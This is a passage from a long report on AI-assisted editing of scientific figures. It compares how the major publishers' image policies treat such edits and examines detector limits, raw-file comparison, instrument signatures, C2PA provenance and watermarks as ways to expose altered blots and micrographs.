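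Specialised training can evidently help software find local AI edits. However, the overall score covers several kinds of forgery and doesn't show how well Integscan finds erasures alone. Its training and test forgeries also came from the same process, so it may do worse with a different editor. It had more trouble with image types missing from its training. When Nandi and Natarajan left micrographs out of the training data and then tested it on them, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.4 out of 100. The same test with flow-cytometry plots gave a score of 63.4. A detector trained and tested on all the types scored 78.9.

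Bik's low opinion of current tools is therefore compatible with the high scores from some laboratories. A detector can do well on clean files, familiar generators and known types of figure, but people who check published papers see images that may be compressed or made with unknown generators. An independent test of the commercial programs on many lightly edited figures would show how far their performance falls below the laboratory scores.

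### When "is it AI?" is the wrong question

Even a perfect AI-image detector would not solve the problem of beautification. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist at the research institute INSAIT, told Times Higher Education that a camera might take a real photograph that AI software then denoises, enlarges, relights or partly fills in. Asking whether the whole image is AI-generated is then an "ill-defined binary question".

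A yes-or-no answer would group together very different uses of AI. Software might find traces of AI in a micrograph because the laboratory used a carefully tested denoising method, because a phone processed the photograph automatically, or because the author used an AI editor to remove an inconvenient structure. A more accurate detector would not separate these cases, since all of them involve AI.

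Gu also warned that "detecting AI involvement is not the same as detecting fraud." A disclosed AI illustration may be entirely legitimate, while a figure edited with conventional software may be seriously misleading. Four simple cases show the mismatch:

| What the author did | Correct answer to "is AI involved?" | Does the figure mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to draw an accurate, disclosed schematic | Yes | No |
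| Denoised a micrograph with a validated, disclosed AI method | Yes | Probably not |
| Erased a faint band with an AI editor | Yes | Yes |
| Erased a faint band with Photoshop's clone stamp | No | Yes |

A journal that treated AI involvement as misconduct would wrongly accuse the first two authors and clear the last. It could also miss the third author's intent. Haihong E, whose team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications developed AEGIS, told Times Higher Education that researchers see many image manipulations as minor modifications, which helps to explain why they are so common. A detector can't distinguish an author who meant to deceive from one who thought the edit was harmless.

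Gu still thinks detectors are useful for choosing which images to examine more closely, but not as the sole basis for an accusation. Proofig similarly advises its users to treat a flag as a reason to examine the image and compare it with the raw data.

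## What do journals allow, and do their rules cover beautification?

Most large publishers restrict or forbid the use of generative AI on images that serve as evidence. An author who submitted a western blot cleaned up by an AI editor would probably break the rules at most leading journals. But some of these rules depend on which tool the author used rather than on how the image changed, so they don't cover certain cosmetic edits.

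### Elsevier's categories

Elsevier has some of the most detailed rules. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, last updated in June 2026, gives authors separate instructions for explanatory images, data visualisations and primary research images.

Authors may use AI to help draw explanatory images. They have to name the tool and its version in the caption, describe how they used it, and mention it again in a general AI statement in the paper.

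Authors may use AI to make plots and other data visualisations only if the picture comes directly from the dataset by a reproducible method that they report in the Methods section. Plotting code that a language model wrote can meet this condition because anyone with the data can rerun it. A plot that an image model has redrawn probably doesn't meet it, even if every bar is the right height. Editors may also ask for a record of the AI use and for the original, unprocessed images.

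Elsevier's summary table lists AI use in primary research images as "Not permitted". Elsevier exempts AI that forms part of the research itself, including AI-assisted imaging, if the authors describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce it. A laboratory can therefore denoise all its micrographs with a tested network before analysing them, but an author apparently can't run the same network just before submission to make one figure look better.

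Elsevier doesn't define where research ends and figure preparation begins, so an author might get around the ban by describing a cosmetic step as a method. That would still be better than not disclosing the step, because readers would learn which software had processed the image.

Elsevier has a separate rule for graphical abstracts, the small pictures that summarise a paper. Citing licensing, it bars authors from making them with general-purpose image generators and directs them to dedicated illustration tools such as BioRender. An author could therefore publish a pathway drawn in ChatGPT as Figure 1, with a disclosure, but could not submit the same drawing as the graphical abstract. The rule may prevent copyright disputes, but it does little about beautification, because a graphical abstract isn't evidence for anything.

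Cell Press, which belongs to Elsevier, tells its authors to follow the same policy, according to Manusights, a commercial guide to journals' requirements.

### A sentence with two readings

The main text of Elsevier's policy is less clear than the table about primary research images. It bars authors from using AI to create or alter images of primary data "that were not directly obtained in the research". Read literally, this covers only data the authors never collected. The researchers with the faint band did run their blot, so they could argue that the ban doesn't stop them from cleaning it with AI.

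Elsevier almost certainly doesn't mean this. The next sentence extends the ban to changes in brightness, contrast and colour balance, which would make little sense if the ban covered only images of data that nobody had obtained. The FAQ on the same page omits the qualifier and bars authors from creating or altering primary research images with AI at all. But Elsevier's explanation of the new rules for authors, *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), repeated the qualifier on 18 August. An author who read only that explanation could misunderstand the rule in good faith. Deleting the qualifier would fix the problem.

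### What is "established" software?

Elsevier wants authors to adjust brightness, contrast and colour balance only with "established image processing software". This is sensible because an AI editor may redraw the whole picture just to brighten it.

The trouble is that the phrase describes a product, and one product can contain both kinds of function. Photoshop is as established as image software gets, and it now includes generative tools. Take three things a researcher might do in it:

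- Moving the brightness slider clearly fits the rule.
- Selecting a smudge and having the program generate new background in its place does not, because that is an AI alteration of a primary image.
- Pressing an automatic "enhance" button could be either, and the researcher may have no way of finding out how the button works.

Marc-Oliver Gewaltig, the writing consultant who advised researchers to plot their own data first, told *Nature*, in the article that Dementia Researcher reposted, that people who don't understand what a tool is doing to their image shouldn't use it. This rule of thumb deals with the button better than Elsevier's wording does. He is also cautious about tools that remove defects, including those built into Photoshop.

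The choice of software also doesn't guarantee a harmless result. An ordinary contrast adjustment can erase the faint band in the earlier example. Elsevier's AI policy refers authors to separate artwork instructions for more on such adjustments, and any rule against erasing the band would have to be in those instructions.

### Springer Nature and the word "generative"

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, introduced a traffic-light system for AI use in *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026). It sorts uses "according to risk level, not by tool type". Green uses, such as polishing an author's English, should be reversible and verifiable. Amber uses may affect interpretation and need human checking. Red uses include fabricating data, creating photorealistic images and producing output that nobody can verify.

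None of the examples is a cleaned-up figure, but such a figure fairly clearly fails the criteria. Readers can't recover an erased band from the published picture or check whether it was ever there, so the edit is neither reversible nor verifiable for them. The green list does include "data cleaning", but that phrase normally means removing duplicate or faulty entries from a dataset, and the list pairs it with deduplication, so applying it to the background of a blot would be a stretch.

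The company's rules for images do depend on the type of tool. In *AI GUIDANCE FOR RESEARCHERS, EDITORS AND REVIEWERS*, its answer to whether authors may publish generative AI images is "Generally no". The ban covers photographs, drawings and scientific diagrams but not tables, flow charts or simple graphs. Springer's policy page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, as it stood in February 2026, lists three exceptions:

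1. Images from agencies that have a contract with the publisher and created them lawfully.
2. Images in articles that are specifically about AI, which editors consider case by case.
3. Images from generative tools built on particular scientific data that people can attribute, check and verify.

Authors must label any such image as AI-generated within the image itself.

Springer Nature's current guidance prohibits using AI to directly generate or manipulate experimental images unless the publisher explicitly approves. It allows changes to brightness and contrast that don't obscure the original information. This advice appears in a list of ways to use AI, so Springer Nature seems to let AI tools make these adjustments, which Elsevier reserves for conventional software.

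Springer Nature treats enhancement separately. In February, authors had to disclose in the caption any use of "non-generative machine learning tools" to manipulate, combine or enhance a figure, so that editors could review it case by case. The current guidance refers instead to "the non-generative use of tools", so the rule now depends on what the author does with a program rather than how the program was built. This makes it easier to apply to Photoshop, because moving a slider is a non-generative use of a program that also has generative functions.

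AI editors make it harder to tell enhancement from generation. An author who asks Nano Banana to remove a little haze from a micrograph may not think they are generating anything, even if the model redraws the picture. If they class the edit as enhancement, they will put a note in the caption when they should have asked the publisher for permission.

A non-generative tool can still be inaccurate. For example, a deterministic denoising network may count as non-generative and still erase a faint structure every time. Springer Nature's case-by-case review could catch this, but only if the editor asks what the network does to faint signals.

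### *Science* and PLOS

The *Science* journals are stricter about illustrations than Elsevier. Since 2023 they have not accepted AI-generated images without the editors' explicit permission, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported. According to Manusights, the restriction now also covers using AI to refine or edit diagrams and other illustrative figures. Authors may use AI to edit or format visualisations of research data if they declare it.

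An AI-drawn pathway therefore needs permission at *Science*, while a restyled plot needs only a declaration. This is odd if the aim is to protect evidence, because an error in a plot can change a reported result. It makes more sense as a response to doubts about copyright and attribution, which are greater for drawings.

The journals also have an image-integrity rule that applies whether or not AI was used. Bioradiations, a publication for laboratory scientists, summarises it as a ban on selectively modifying, enhancing or obscuring any part of an image. That would cover removing the faint band with either a generative editor or the clone stamp. The same summary lists AI-modified images as unacceptable.

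Rockefeller University's *AI-generated images for use in scientific communication* describes a breach of the AI-image policies at *Science* or Springer Nature as scientific misconduct. The US federal rules define misconduct more narrowly, because they also require at least recklessness.

PLOS, the non-profit publisher of *PLOS One*, relies more on disclosure. It updated its AI policy in 2026, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*. Authors must report which tools they used, how they used them and how they evaluated the output, according to Dementia Researcher. Manusights adds that they must disclose AI use in a figure's legend and must not use AI to fabricate or misrepresent primary data.

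For beautification, the more useful rule is in PLOS's ordinary instructions for preparing figures, where PLOS tells authors not to adjust an image file in any way that "could lead to misinterpretation" of the information in the original. The rule is about an edit's effect, so it applies equally to an AI editor, a clone stamp and a contrast slider. Its weakness is that authors are the first to judge whether an edit could mislead. The researchers who wanted a cleaner blot believed that the faint band meant nothing, so they might have sincerely concluded that nobody would be misled.

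### The medical journals

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and related medical journals, revised its AI guidance in August 2026. The revision explains when authors must disclose AI use and why some uses are prohibited, according to *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from the US standards body NISO. The details about images come from *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), an article on the rheumatology news site RheumNow.

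According to RheumNow, authors may not submit clinical images created or manipulated with AI, unless the AI was part of a formally disclosed research method. They may still adjust brightness and contrast uniformly or replace a background with a solid colour. They must name the software and its version, and keep the unedited originals for review.

The permission to replace backgrounds is unusual because it explicitly accepts a cosmetic change. This is reasonable for a photograph of a patient's hand against a cluttered desk, since the desk has no medical meaning. On a western blot, the same edit could remove evidence of a protein fragment. JAMA's rule, as RheumNow describes it, is about clinical images and doesn't mention blots. But authors used to replacing backgrounds in clinical images could easily do the same with blots, so the guidance would be safer if it only allowed replacing backgrounds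 that contain no data.

Many medical journals also take guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in its January recommendations. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose whether they used AI, including "image creators", and to describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used it. Authors are responsible for checking the output. Failure to disclose AI use may require corrective action, and editors may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances.

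The section has no rule about which images authors may edit with AI. Under this section alone, the doctors who straightened the ruler were at fault mainly for not mentioning the edit and not checking the result. The *New England Journal of Medicine* editor's note on that retraction is slightly broader, because its call for disclosure also covers changes authors make by hand.

### Four edits under five sets of rules

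The table shows how the rules differ on particular edits, assuming the author uses AI for each one. "Unclear" means that the rules, or published summaries of them, support more than one answer.

| Edit | Elsevier and Cell Press | Springer Nature | *Science* journals | PLOS | JAMA Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening a ruler in a clinical photograph | Barred by the FAQ; main text unclear | Barred without the publisher's approval | Barred without permission | Barred if it could mislead; otherwise disclose | Barred |
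| Denoising a micrograph | Allowed as a research method; barred as figure preparation | Non-generative: disclose for review. Generative: barred without approval | Unclear | Disclose; barred if it could mislead | Allowed as a disclosed research method; otherwise unclear |
| Restyling a plot | Allowed if reproducible from the data | Allowed for fonts and colours | Allowed with a declaration | Disclose in the legend | Allowed; disclose in the legend |
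| Drawing a pathway diagram | Allowed with disclosure | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Needs permission | Disclose in the legend | Unclear |

The five publishers come closest to agreement on the edit that scrambled the numbers on the ruler. Only PLOS might allow it in principle, but scrambled numbers on a scale could plainly mislead somebody. The edit would also have broken the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s 2004 rule against moving a specific feature, which doesn't mention AI, so editors could have objected without a new policy.

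Denoising is harder to classify. According to Manusights, *Science* lets authors use AI as a component of their research if they declare it, but Bioradiations' summary makes no exception for AI-modified images from a research method. A biologist with a validated denoising network would have to ask the editor. At the JAMA Network, a micrograph of a patient's tissue would presumably count as a clinical image, but it is less clear whether a micrograph of cultured cells would.

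All five publishers allow authors to restyle plots with AI in some form. This is probably too relaxed, given the errors image models make when they redraw charts. Elsevier deals with this risk best because it requires that the plot be reproducible from the data, which favours editing the plot's code. Springer Nature forbids authors to alter the authenticity of the data, but an author who hasn't noticed that a bar changed height will believe they complied.

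Journals differ most on the pathway diagram, from disclosure at Elsevier to a near-ban at Springer Nature. JAMA's position is unclear because "clinical" may or may not apply to "illustrations" in RheumNow's wording, "clinical images, illustrations, video, and audio".

### How common such rules are

*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026), a survey in *Frontiers in Neurology*, gives a rough idea of how widely journals have adopted AI rules. Two researchers independently read the author instructions of 100 leading neurology journals and recorded the policies in force on 31 July 2025:

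| Use of AI | Journals that allow it | Journals that prohibit it | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | 93 | 0 | 7 |
| Generating content | 77 | 16 | 7 |
| Generating images | 37 | 39 | 24 |

Of the 100 journals, 96 required authors to disclose their use of AI. The journals were almost evenly split on images, and about a quarter did not address them.

The survey recorded whether journals allowed authors to generate images, not whether they allowed authors to edit them. Its yes-or-no format also can't represent a policy such as Elsevier's current one, which permits AI-generated flow charts but forbids AI-generated micrographs. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether journals allow beautification. The survey also predates the 2026 updates. Springer Nature, Wiley and Elsevier published 47 of the 100 journals, so the results reflect fewer than 100 independent decisions.

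Other fields may be further behind. The neurology survey cites a study of ophthalmology journals in which only two-thirds had any AI policy.

*AI-Generated Figures in Academic Publishing* (Chen, 2026), a March review of 12 publishers and journals, is not a safe guide to the rules. Chen says *Nature* subjects AI-generated conceptual illustrations to extra scrutiny and that Springer Nature's policy is in line with this. But Springer's own page from February bars generative images, including scientific diagrams, and allows only the three exceptions. Chen also presents *Science* as relying on general integrity standards and peer review, although the *Science* journals have required explicit permission for AI images since 2023. A researcher who trusted the review could submit an AI-drawn diagram to either publisher, disclose it properly and still break the rules.

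Chen has an apparent interest in a favourable reading. The review repeatedly recommends SciDraw, an AI platform for scientific illustration, and in the acknowledgments Chen thanks SciDraw's developers for providing access and generating all five example figures. This doesn't prove that the connection caused the errors. Policies change quickly, and Chen is right that publishers rarely address borderline cases, such as using AI to improve a figure's colours. But where the review conflicts with the publishers' own pages, those pages are the better authority.

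### How many authors disclose AI use

Disclosure rules only work if authors follow them, and few authors report using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, one on submissions to JAMA Network journals and the other on submissions to BMJ journals. The letters found disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7%. The JAMA Network letter, by Perlis and colleagues, covers disclosures since those journals began to require them in 2023.

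These rates cover any use of AI in preparing a manuscript, so they don't show how many authors used it on a figure. At the JAMA Network, 68% of the disclosures mentioned correcting or refining language. The remaining 32% could include translation, literature searches and many other uses, so it isn't an estimate for images.

The true rate of AI use is probably higher than the disclosed rate. RheumNow reports that some authors don't disclose it because they fear that editors will judge their paper unfairly, or because they are unfamiliar with disclosure. Authors who have used AI to clean up a blot have another reason to stay silent if the journal bans such edits, because disclosing the edit would mean admitting that the figure breaks the rules. Disclosure statements will therefore reveal very little about how common beautification is at the journals that prohibit it most firmly.

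### Ban, disclosure or rules by kind of figure?

*Nature* ruled out generative images in June 2023. According to Artnet News, its editors argued that researchers and publishers need to know where images come from to verify them, and also cited consent, privacy and copyright. For primary research images, a ban also spares authors from deciding whether a smudge or a faint band matters, which is the decision they get wrong when they beautify a figure. Elisabeth Bik, who now accepts some uses of AI, struggled to think of a case in which authors could properly present a generated image as primary evidence.

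Many people who beautify figures aren't trying to cheat, and for blots and micrographs this weakens the objection that journals can't reliably enforce a ban. Critics can argue that detectors and reviewers miss many AI images, so honest authors would give up a useful tool while dishonest ones carried on. But the researchers behind the ruler photograph said they hadn't known the journal's policy. A plain question at submission, such as "Did you use AI to change any photograph, scan or blot?", might have stopped them.

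The objection is much stronger for diagrams, where a ban takes a cheap method of illustration away from researchers who can't afford an artist. The errors it prevents are often ones a knowledgeable reader could find by looking at the diagram. *Nature*'s concerns about copyright and attribution still apply to diagrams, but they are separate from accuracy.

Supporters of disclosure would let authors use AI if they report it. Todd Carpenter, who directs NISO, told *Nature* that standards of rigour vary between fields but "we all know what transparency looks like". Disclosure keeps useful methods available and lets editors know which figures to compare with the originals.

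But authors can only disclose what they know. Suppose the researchers with the faint band had written, "We used an AI image editor to clean the background of Figure 2." This would be true and would satisfy many disclosure rules, but readers would not learn that a band had disappeared, because the researchers might not have noticed. Gewaltig goes further and asks for a record of exactly how and why the author altered the image. That would help with deliberate changes, but not with changes the tool made on its own.

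Elsevier sets different rules for different kinds of figures. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, the ethicist who sees great potential in AI illustration, also thinks the ethical issues are "very different" for images that serve as evidence and images that explain something. According to MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations*, an international set of guidelines for medical writing makes a similar distinction, prohibiting generative AI for creating or manipulating primary research images but allowing it for workflow diagrams if authors disclose it. This approach fits the risks well because it is strictest about the images readers are least able to check.

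Figures don't always fit into one category. The medical-writing guidelines count flow-cytometry plots as primary research images, whereas Elsevier lists plots as data visualisations, so the same figure could face a ban under one set of rules and a reproducibility condition under the other. A single figure may also contain a micrograph, arrows drawn on it and a bar chart of the researchers' counts. Even within one image, something that looks like a label may be part of the evidence, as the ruler in the airway photograph was.

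Editors could handle most of these cases by applying the rules to each element separately and treating as evidence anything that a reader might measure or count. They would also need a rule about an edit's effects, like the one at PLOS, because a ban on AI doesn't cover a band that an author erases by hand. This combination would cover beautification better than any of the three approaches alone, but to apply it, an editor has to know what the image looked like before it was edited.

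## Can raw files and provenance records show what detection misses?

A journal editor who compares a figure with its raw file (the file the instrument saved) will see that a band was erased, even when the edit looks perfect. Provenance records, such as edit logs and signed metadata, can help show that the raw file is genuine. But few laboratory instruments appear to sign their images so far, and journals ask for raw files mainly for blots and gels.

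An editor with the raw file can check whether a figure matches the recording instead of whether it looks altered. Jinjin Gu, who called the yes-or-no question about AI ill-defined, told Times Higher Education that academics should concentrate on "positive authentication and provenance". Comparison with the raw file suits beautified figures well because it works the same way whether the author used an AI editor or the clone stamp, and regardless of intent.

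### Subtracting the recording from the figure

A thorough comparison has five steps:

1. Obtain the file that the instrument saved.
2. Find the area that the published panel shows, then crop, rotate and resize it until the two images line up.
3. Apply the adjustments that the authors declared to the raw image.
4. Subtract the result from the published panel, pixel by pixel.
5. Examine whatever is left.

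Take a patch of 12 pixels, with brightness again running from 0 to 100. It contains one dark speck, at 62. The authors say they brightened the whole image by 10. Figure A is the patch with only that change, and in Figure B somebody has also removed the speck:

| Raw file | Figure A | Left over from A | Figure B | Left over from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 79 81 80 | 90 89 91 90 | 0 0 0 0 | 90 89 91 90 | 0 0 0 0 |
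| 81 62 80 79 | 91 72 90 89 | 0 0 0 0 | 91 90 90 89 | 0 18 0 0 |
| 80 80 78 81 | 90 90 88 91 | 0 0 0 0 | 90 90 88 91 | 0 0 0 0 |

Figure B looks natural on its own, but the subtraction leaves an 18 where the speck was. The method can work even if the authors declared nothing. Eleven pixels in Figure B are 10 steps brighter than in the raw file and one is 28 steps brighter, so the examiner can work out the general adjustment and see which pixel doesn't fit.

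Subtracting real figures never gives a result this clean, because resizing and compression change most pixels slightly. But random errors of about 3 steps would average out to around 0.15 over a band of 400 pixels, so the 5-step difference from the missing faint band would still stand out. Poor alignment is a bigger problem because it leaves outlines around every band. An AI editor that redrew the whole picture might leave differences everywhere, and the examiner would then know that the declared adjustments didn't produce the figure.

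An empty result doesn't prove that a figure is acceptable. If the authors declared the stronger contrast adjustment from the earlier example, applying it to the raw image would erase the faint band there too, and the examiner would find no difference. Somebody therefore also has to look at the unadjusted file.

### What journals ask authors to hand over

The requirements are strictest for blots. For manuscripts submitted since 1 April 2026, PLOS Ecosystems' *Figures* requires the original, uncropped and minimally adjusted image of every blot and gel before acceptance. Authors must label the lanes and mark any left out of the figure. They must also keep the background noise and include and explain any non-specific bands, which come from something other than the intended protein. The researchers with the faint band would therefore have had to show it, even if they were right that it meant nothing.

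The *Journal of Cell Biology*'s *Submission Guidelines* require uncropped and unprocessed images of gels and blots. Reviewers see them with the revised manuscript, and readers can download them from the published article. Nature Portfolio journals also publish unprocessed gels and blots with the final paper, according to a summary by AMED, Japan's medical research agency. Other journals, such as the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, only reserve the right to ask for the original images, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tackling Science's Nasty Photoshop Problem* (2025).

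Many of these files are copies of the raw data. PLOS Ecosystems asks authors to combine the originals into one PDF of up to 20 MB or deposit them in a repository, and the *Journal of Cell Biology* also accepts PDFs. A reader can spot a missing band by eye in a PDF, but exporting to PDF usually discards the instrument's metadata and may reduce the resolution, which makes an exact subtraction harder. PLOS Ecosystems can demand the files in their original format if it needs to investigate further.

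Journals ask for less with micrographs. The *Journal of Cell Biology* asks authors to report the microscope, lens, camera and any processing, including gamma adjustments, but its rule on publishing source data covers only gels, blots and similar tests. EMBO Press, which publishes *The EMBO Journal*, goes further. Its coordinator asked for the data behind 22 of one paper's figure panels, nine of which involved micrographs or blots (Sonntag, 2024, *SourceData Checklist*). The authors could upload the image files, deposit them in a public archive such as the BioImage Archive, or leave a note saying what they couldn't supply.

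Guidance differs on what should happen when the original image is missing. Springer's *Digital image integrity* says editors may halt peer review if unprocessed files are unavailable, but it also tells authors without originals to be ready to show images from repeat experiments. COPE says in its 2023 slides that replacement images are no substitute for missing raw data. COPE's position is better for checking a figure, because a repeat experiment may support the paper's conclusion but can't show what the authors removed from the first blot.

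### What happens when editors ask

The best-known evidence comes from *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020). Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, handled 180 manuscripts between early 2017 and September 2019. He asked for the raw data behind 41 of them before he would send them to reviewers, usually because the results seemed "too beautiful to be true", for example with very short error bars or a huge effect.

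Researchers withdrew 21 manuscripts without sending any raw data. Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient. Only one manuscript went on to peer review and publication. Of the 19 rejected, nine came with partial data or none, and seven had raw data that did not match the results.

Fourteen of the 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals. Twelve were in journals that required or recommended sharing raw data with readers on request, so Miyakawa wrote to those authors as a reader to ask for it. Ten didn't reply, one declined, and one sent data for only one of the six samples in each condition. Promising to share data after publication is evidently a poor substitute for providing it beforehand.

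Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. This is plausible, but authors might also have preferred a less demanding journal, since he had asked for exact p-values and statistical corrections in the same message. Researchers often fail to share data even when nobody suspects them. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that only 52% of requests to brain-imaging researchers got a reply, and 29% produced anything useful.

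Another editor got a similar response when he suspected paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* (2021) reports that he would not continue peer review or publication unless authors supplied raw data. This stopped ten accepted papers and 30 under review. Almost none of the authors answered, despite up to ten reminders.

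The six manuscripts that lost their acceptance at the American Society for Microbiology had also already raised concerns. These results therefore cannot be used to estimate how many ordinary figures would fail a comparison, and they do not separate cosmetic editing from fabrication. Bramley (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, describes a fairer way to check clinical trials. For nine months, the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial it sent to reviewers. Journals that now collect every author's blots could do something similar by reporting how many figures differ from them.

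Asking every author for data also avoids singling people out. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, an October 2026 editorial in *EXCLI Journal*, acknowledges that honest authors may take a request for data as a sign of distrust. *Molecular Brain* has required authors to deposit their data, including tissue images and uncropped blots, since March 2020, so a request no longer depends on the editor's suspicions.

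Raw files can also help an author under suspicion. On PubPeer, Elisabeth Bik questioned sharp transitions in a blot. Baoli Hu replied with a scan of the original film and the uncropped blot, which was already in the paper's published source data. Hu suggested that scanning or a change of resolution had caused the transitions. Readers could judge this explanation, which they couldn't have done from the published panel.

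### How an instrument can sign an image

An ordinary raw file doesn't prove where it came from. *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research* (Jones, 2024), a report funded by the publishers' association STM, explains how an instrument could add that proof. The instrument's software puts the image and metadata through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. It then encrypts the string with a secret key stored in the instrument to produce a digital signature. An editor recalculates the string from the file and decrypts the signature with the matching public key. If the two strings are the same, that instrument made the file and nobody has changed it since.

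The laboratory supplier Cytiva already offers a version of this. Its *Ensuring image integrity in scientific research* (2024) describes a fingerprint made with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and a free program that can check up to a thousand images in seconds. According to the company's *Image integrity checker*, the program works with two of its imaging systems if their software is recent enough.

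The hash changes completely if even one pixel changes from 80 to 81, so a mismatch doesn't show whether an edit was trivial or serious. Almost every published panel would fail the test, because authors crop and label their figures. The signature is useful for certifying the raw file, which the editor must then compare with the figure.

### Edit histories and watermarks

The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, can also track what happens to an image after capture by attaching a signed record, called Content Credentials, to the file. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, the record can show who made or changed a file, when, with what device or program, and which edits they made. An editor could learn from it that somebody had cropped a blot and altered its colours, but not why they did so or whether the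 change was scientifically acceptable.

Photoshop supports Content Credentials, but users have to switch them on. The credentials are also easy to lose. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Integrity, Content Provenance, and C2PA* (2025) invited readers to check the credentials of the picture at the top of the post, but WordPress, the blog's publishing system, had stripped them out. Taking a screenshot also loses them, because it creates a new file.

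Watermarks survive such handling better. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the pixels of images that participating AI models produce, and other companies, including OpenAI, have adopted it. The Office of Research Integrity describes it as robust to most cropping, resizing, heavy JPEG compression and screenshots. A watermark in a western blot would give an editor a strong reason to ask for the original, but it wouldn't show what the model had changed. The absence of a watermark proves little, because the author could have used a model that doesn't add one or edited the image by hand with a clone stamp tool.

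Some laboratory software keeps an edit log. Quality Magazine describes a log in Zeiss microscope software that records who did what, when and why. LICORbio's *Regulatory Products and Services* describes time-stamped logs for the company's blot imagers, in a software version designed for laboratories that must meet US rules on electronic records. These logs could document a deliberate adjustment in detail, but if a researcher exports the picture and changes it in an AI editor, the log won't record those changes.

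### Adoption by 2026

Microscope makers have been slower than camera makers to adopt C2PA. Nikon, which makes both, offers C2PA signing on selected cameras and promotes it to news organisations and photographers. In March 2025, a commenter on a Scholarly Kitchen article noted that the laboratory suppliers named in the article had not joined C2PA, although the photography arms of several instrument makers had.

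Jones interviewed nine people, including representatives of microscopy companies. One said the company had followed community initiatives for 10 or 15 years and "still there are no standards". The company wanted clear guidelines before investing. Publishers can hardly require signatures that most microscopes don't produce. Jones also warns that such a rule could exclude researchers with older instruments, and suggests letting a repository sign their images on upload instead.

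STM seems to have chosen that approach. In April, van Rossum (2026) announced in *Trust and Integrity* that the association was preparing a pilot. A researcher would upload an image to a secure repository, which would sign and store it. An editor would later compare the stored image with the figure in the manuscript. The head of the research group might also certify the image.

Having the repository sign files at upload would work with any instrument, but it proves less than signing at capture. If the researchers erased the faint band before uploading the blot, the repository would sign the edited version. Uploading straight after the experiment would reduce this risk, because most such editing probably happens later, when people prepare figures.

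### Three proposals from Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues found that their reviewers did no better than chance at recognising altered images. They then proposed a three-step procedure for journals but did not test it.

They would first require original, uncropped images at submission, such as whole blot membranes and time-stamped photographs. This is their most useful proposal against beautification, provided that someone compares the originals with the figures. PLOS Ecosystems doesn't ask for them until just before acceptance. Early checks save reviewers from working on a paper with a misleading figure, but authors must prepare files for papers that the journal may reject anyway.

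Staff would then examine the metadata and immediately flag any image with no record of its origin. A photograph's metadata include EXIF data, which normally record the camera, its settings and the time. A wrong date or an unexpected program could be a helpful clue. But flagging missing metadata would often raise false alarms, since ordinary exporting and some online platforms remove it. If a journal asked for blots as PDFs, for example, it could flag files that lack camera data only because researchers followed its instructions. People can also rewrite unsigned EXIF data with ordinary software.

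In the last step, reviewers search for biological inconsistencies, which makes good use of their knowledge. This search may expose a fabricated result, but it probably won't reveal that a faint band is missing.

### Forged originals and lost records

Someone who can fake a figure may also be able to fake its raw file. An image model could draw an uncropped blot, and a reviewer might well believe it. But the forger has more to get right, because the size markers, the unused lanes and every panel cropped from the blot must all agree. Some people fail at this, and *An extra pair of eyes* (2025) describes a retracted paper whose authors supplied raw data that contained the same problems as the figures and some new ones.

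Signatures make forgery harder but not impossible. Someone could photograph a fake image with a signing camera and get a valid signature. According to the encyclopedia article *Content Credentials*, a flaw in one Nikon camera also let people combine authentic photographs with other images and get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates.

The objection is weaker for beautification. Researchers who think they have only removed a smudge have little reason to forge a raw file and may willingly send the real one. Raw files should therefore expose careless cleaning more reliably than determined fraud, as long as the researchers didn't delete the original or save the edited picture over it.

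However, honest researchers do lose files and metadata. According to a notice from STM for an April 2026 webinar, gaps in the metadata of microscope images limit what many integrity investigations can verify. *Better reporting is better science*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, finds that papers too often leave out details about microscope use. It proposes a short checklist with fields that software can read. QUAREP-LiMi, the consortium behind the checklist, says on its *Impact and Recognition* page that Springer Nature tried out a similar reporting table at several journals until June 2026. Until such records are routine, a missing file is a reason to ask questions but can't establish misconduct.

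### Time, money and what counts as raw

Comparing a panel with its raw file takes work, especially when the two don't line up. One editor told Jones that requirements could create "huge amounts of bureaucracy". Software could do much of the aligning and subtracting, but a person would still have to decide whether a difference matters.

Microscope files can also be far larger than PLOS's 20 MB limit for a PDF, so somebody has to pay to store them. *Blind spots on western blots* (2022) recommends that journals routinely request full-length blots, but warns that this could disadvantage laboratories with limited resources. As a compromise, it suggests asking for at least one full blot for each type of test. This blot would show that the test worked as described, but would not reveal a band that the authors had erased from any other blot.

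Instruments also often process images before saving them, so even a "raw" file may already have been altered. Cytiva's blot imaging, for example, can take several pictures in succession and average each pixel to reduce noise while preserving the relative brightness of the bands. Averaging 16 pictures would cut random noise to about a quarter of its level in a single picture. This is a sensible way to measure a faint band, and it treats every pixel alike. But if an instrument used a neural network to denoise its images before signing them, the signature would be equally valid even if the network had erased the band. Phone photographs present the same problem.

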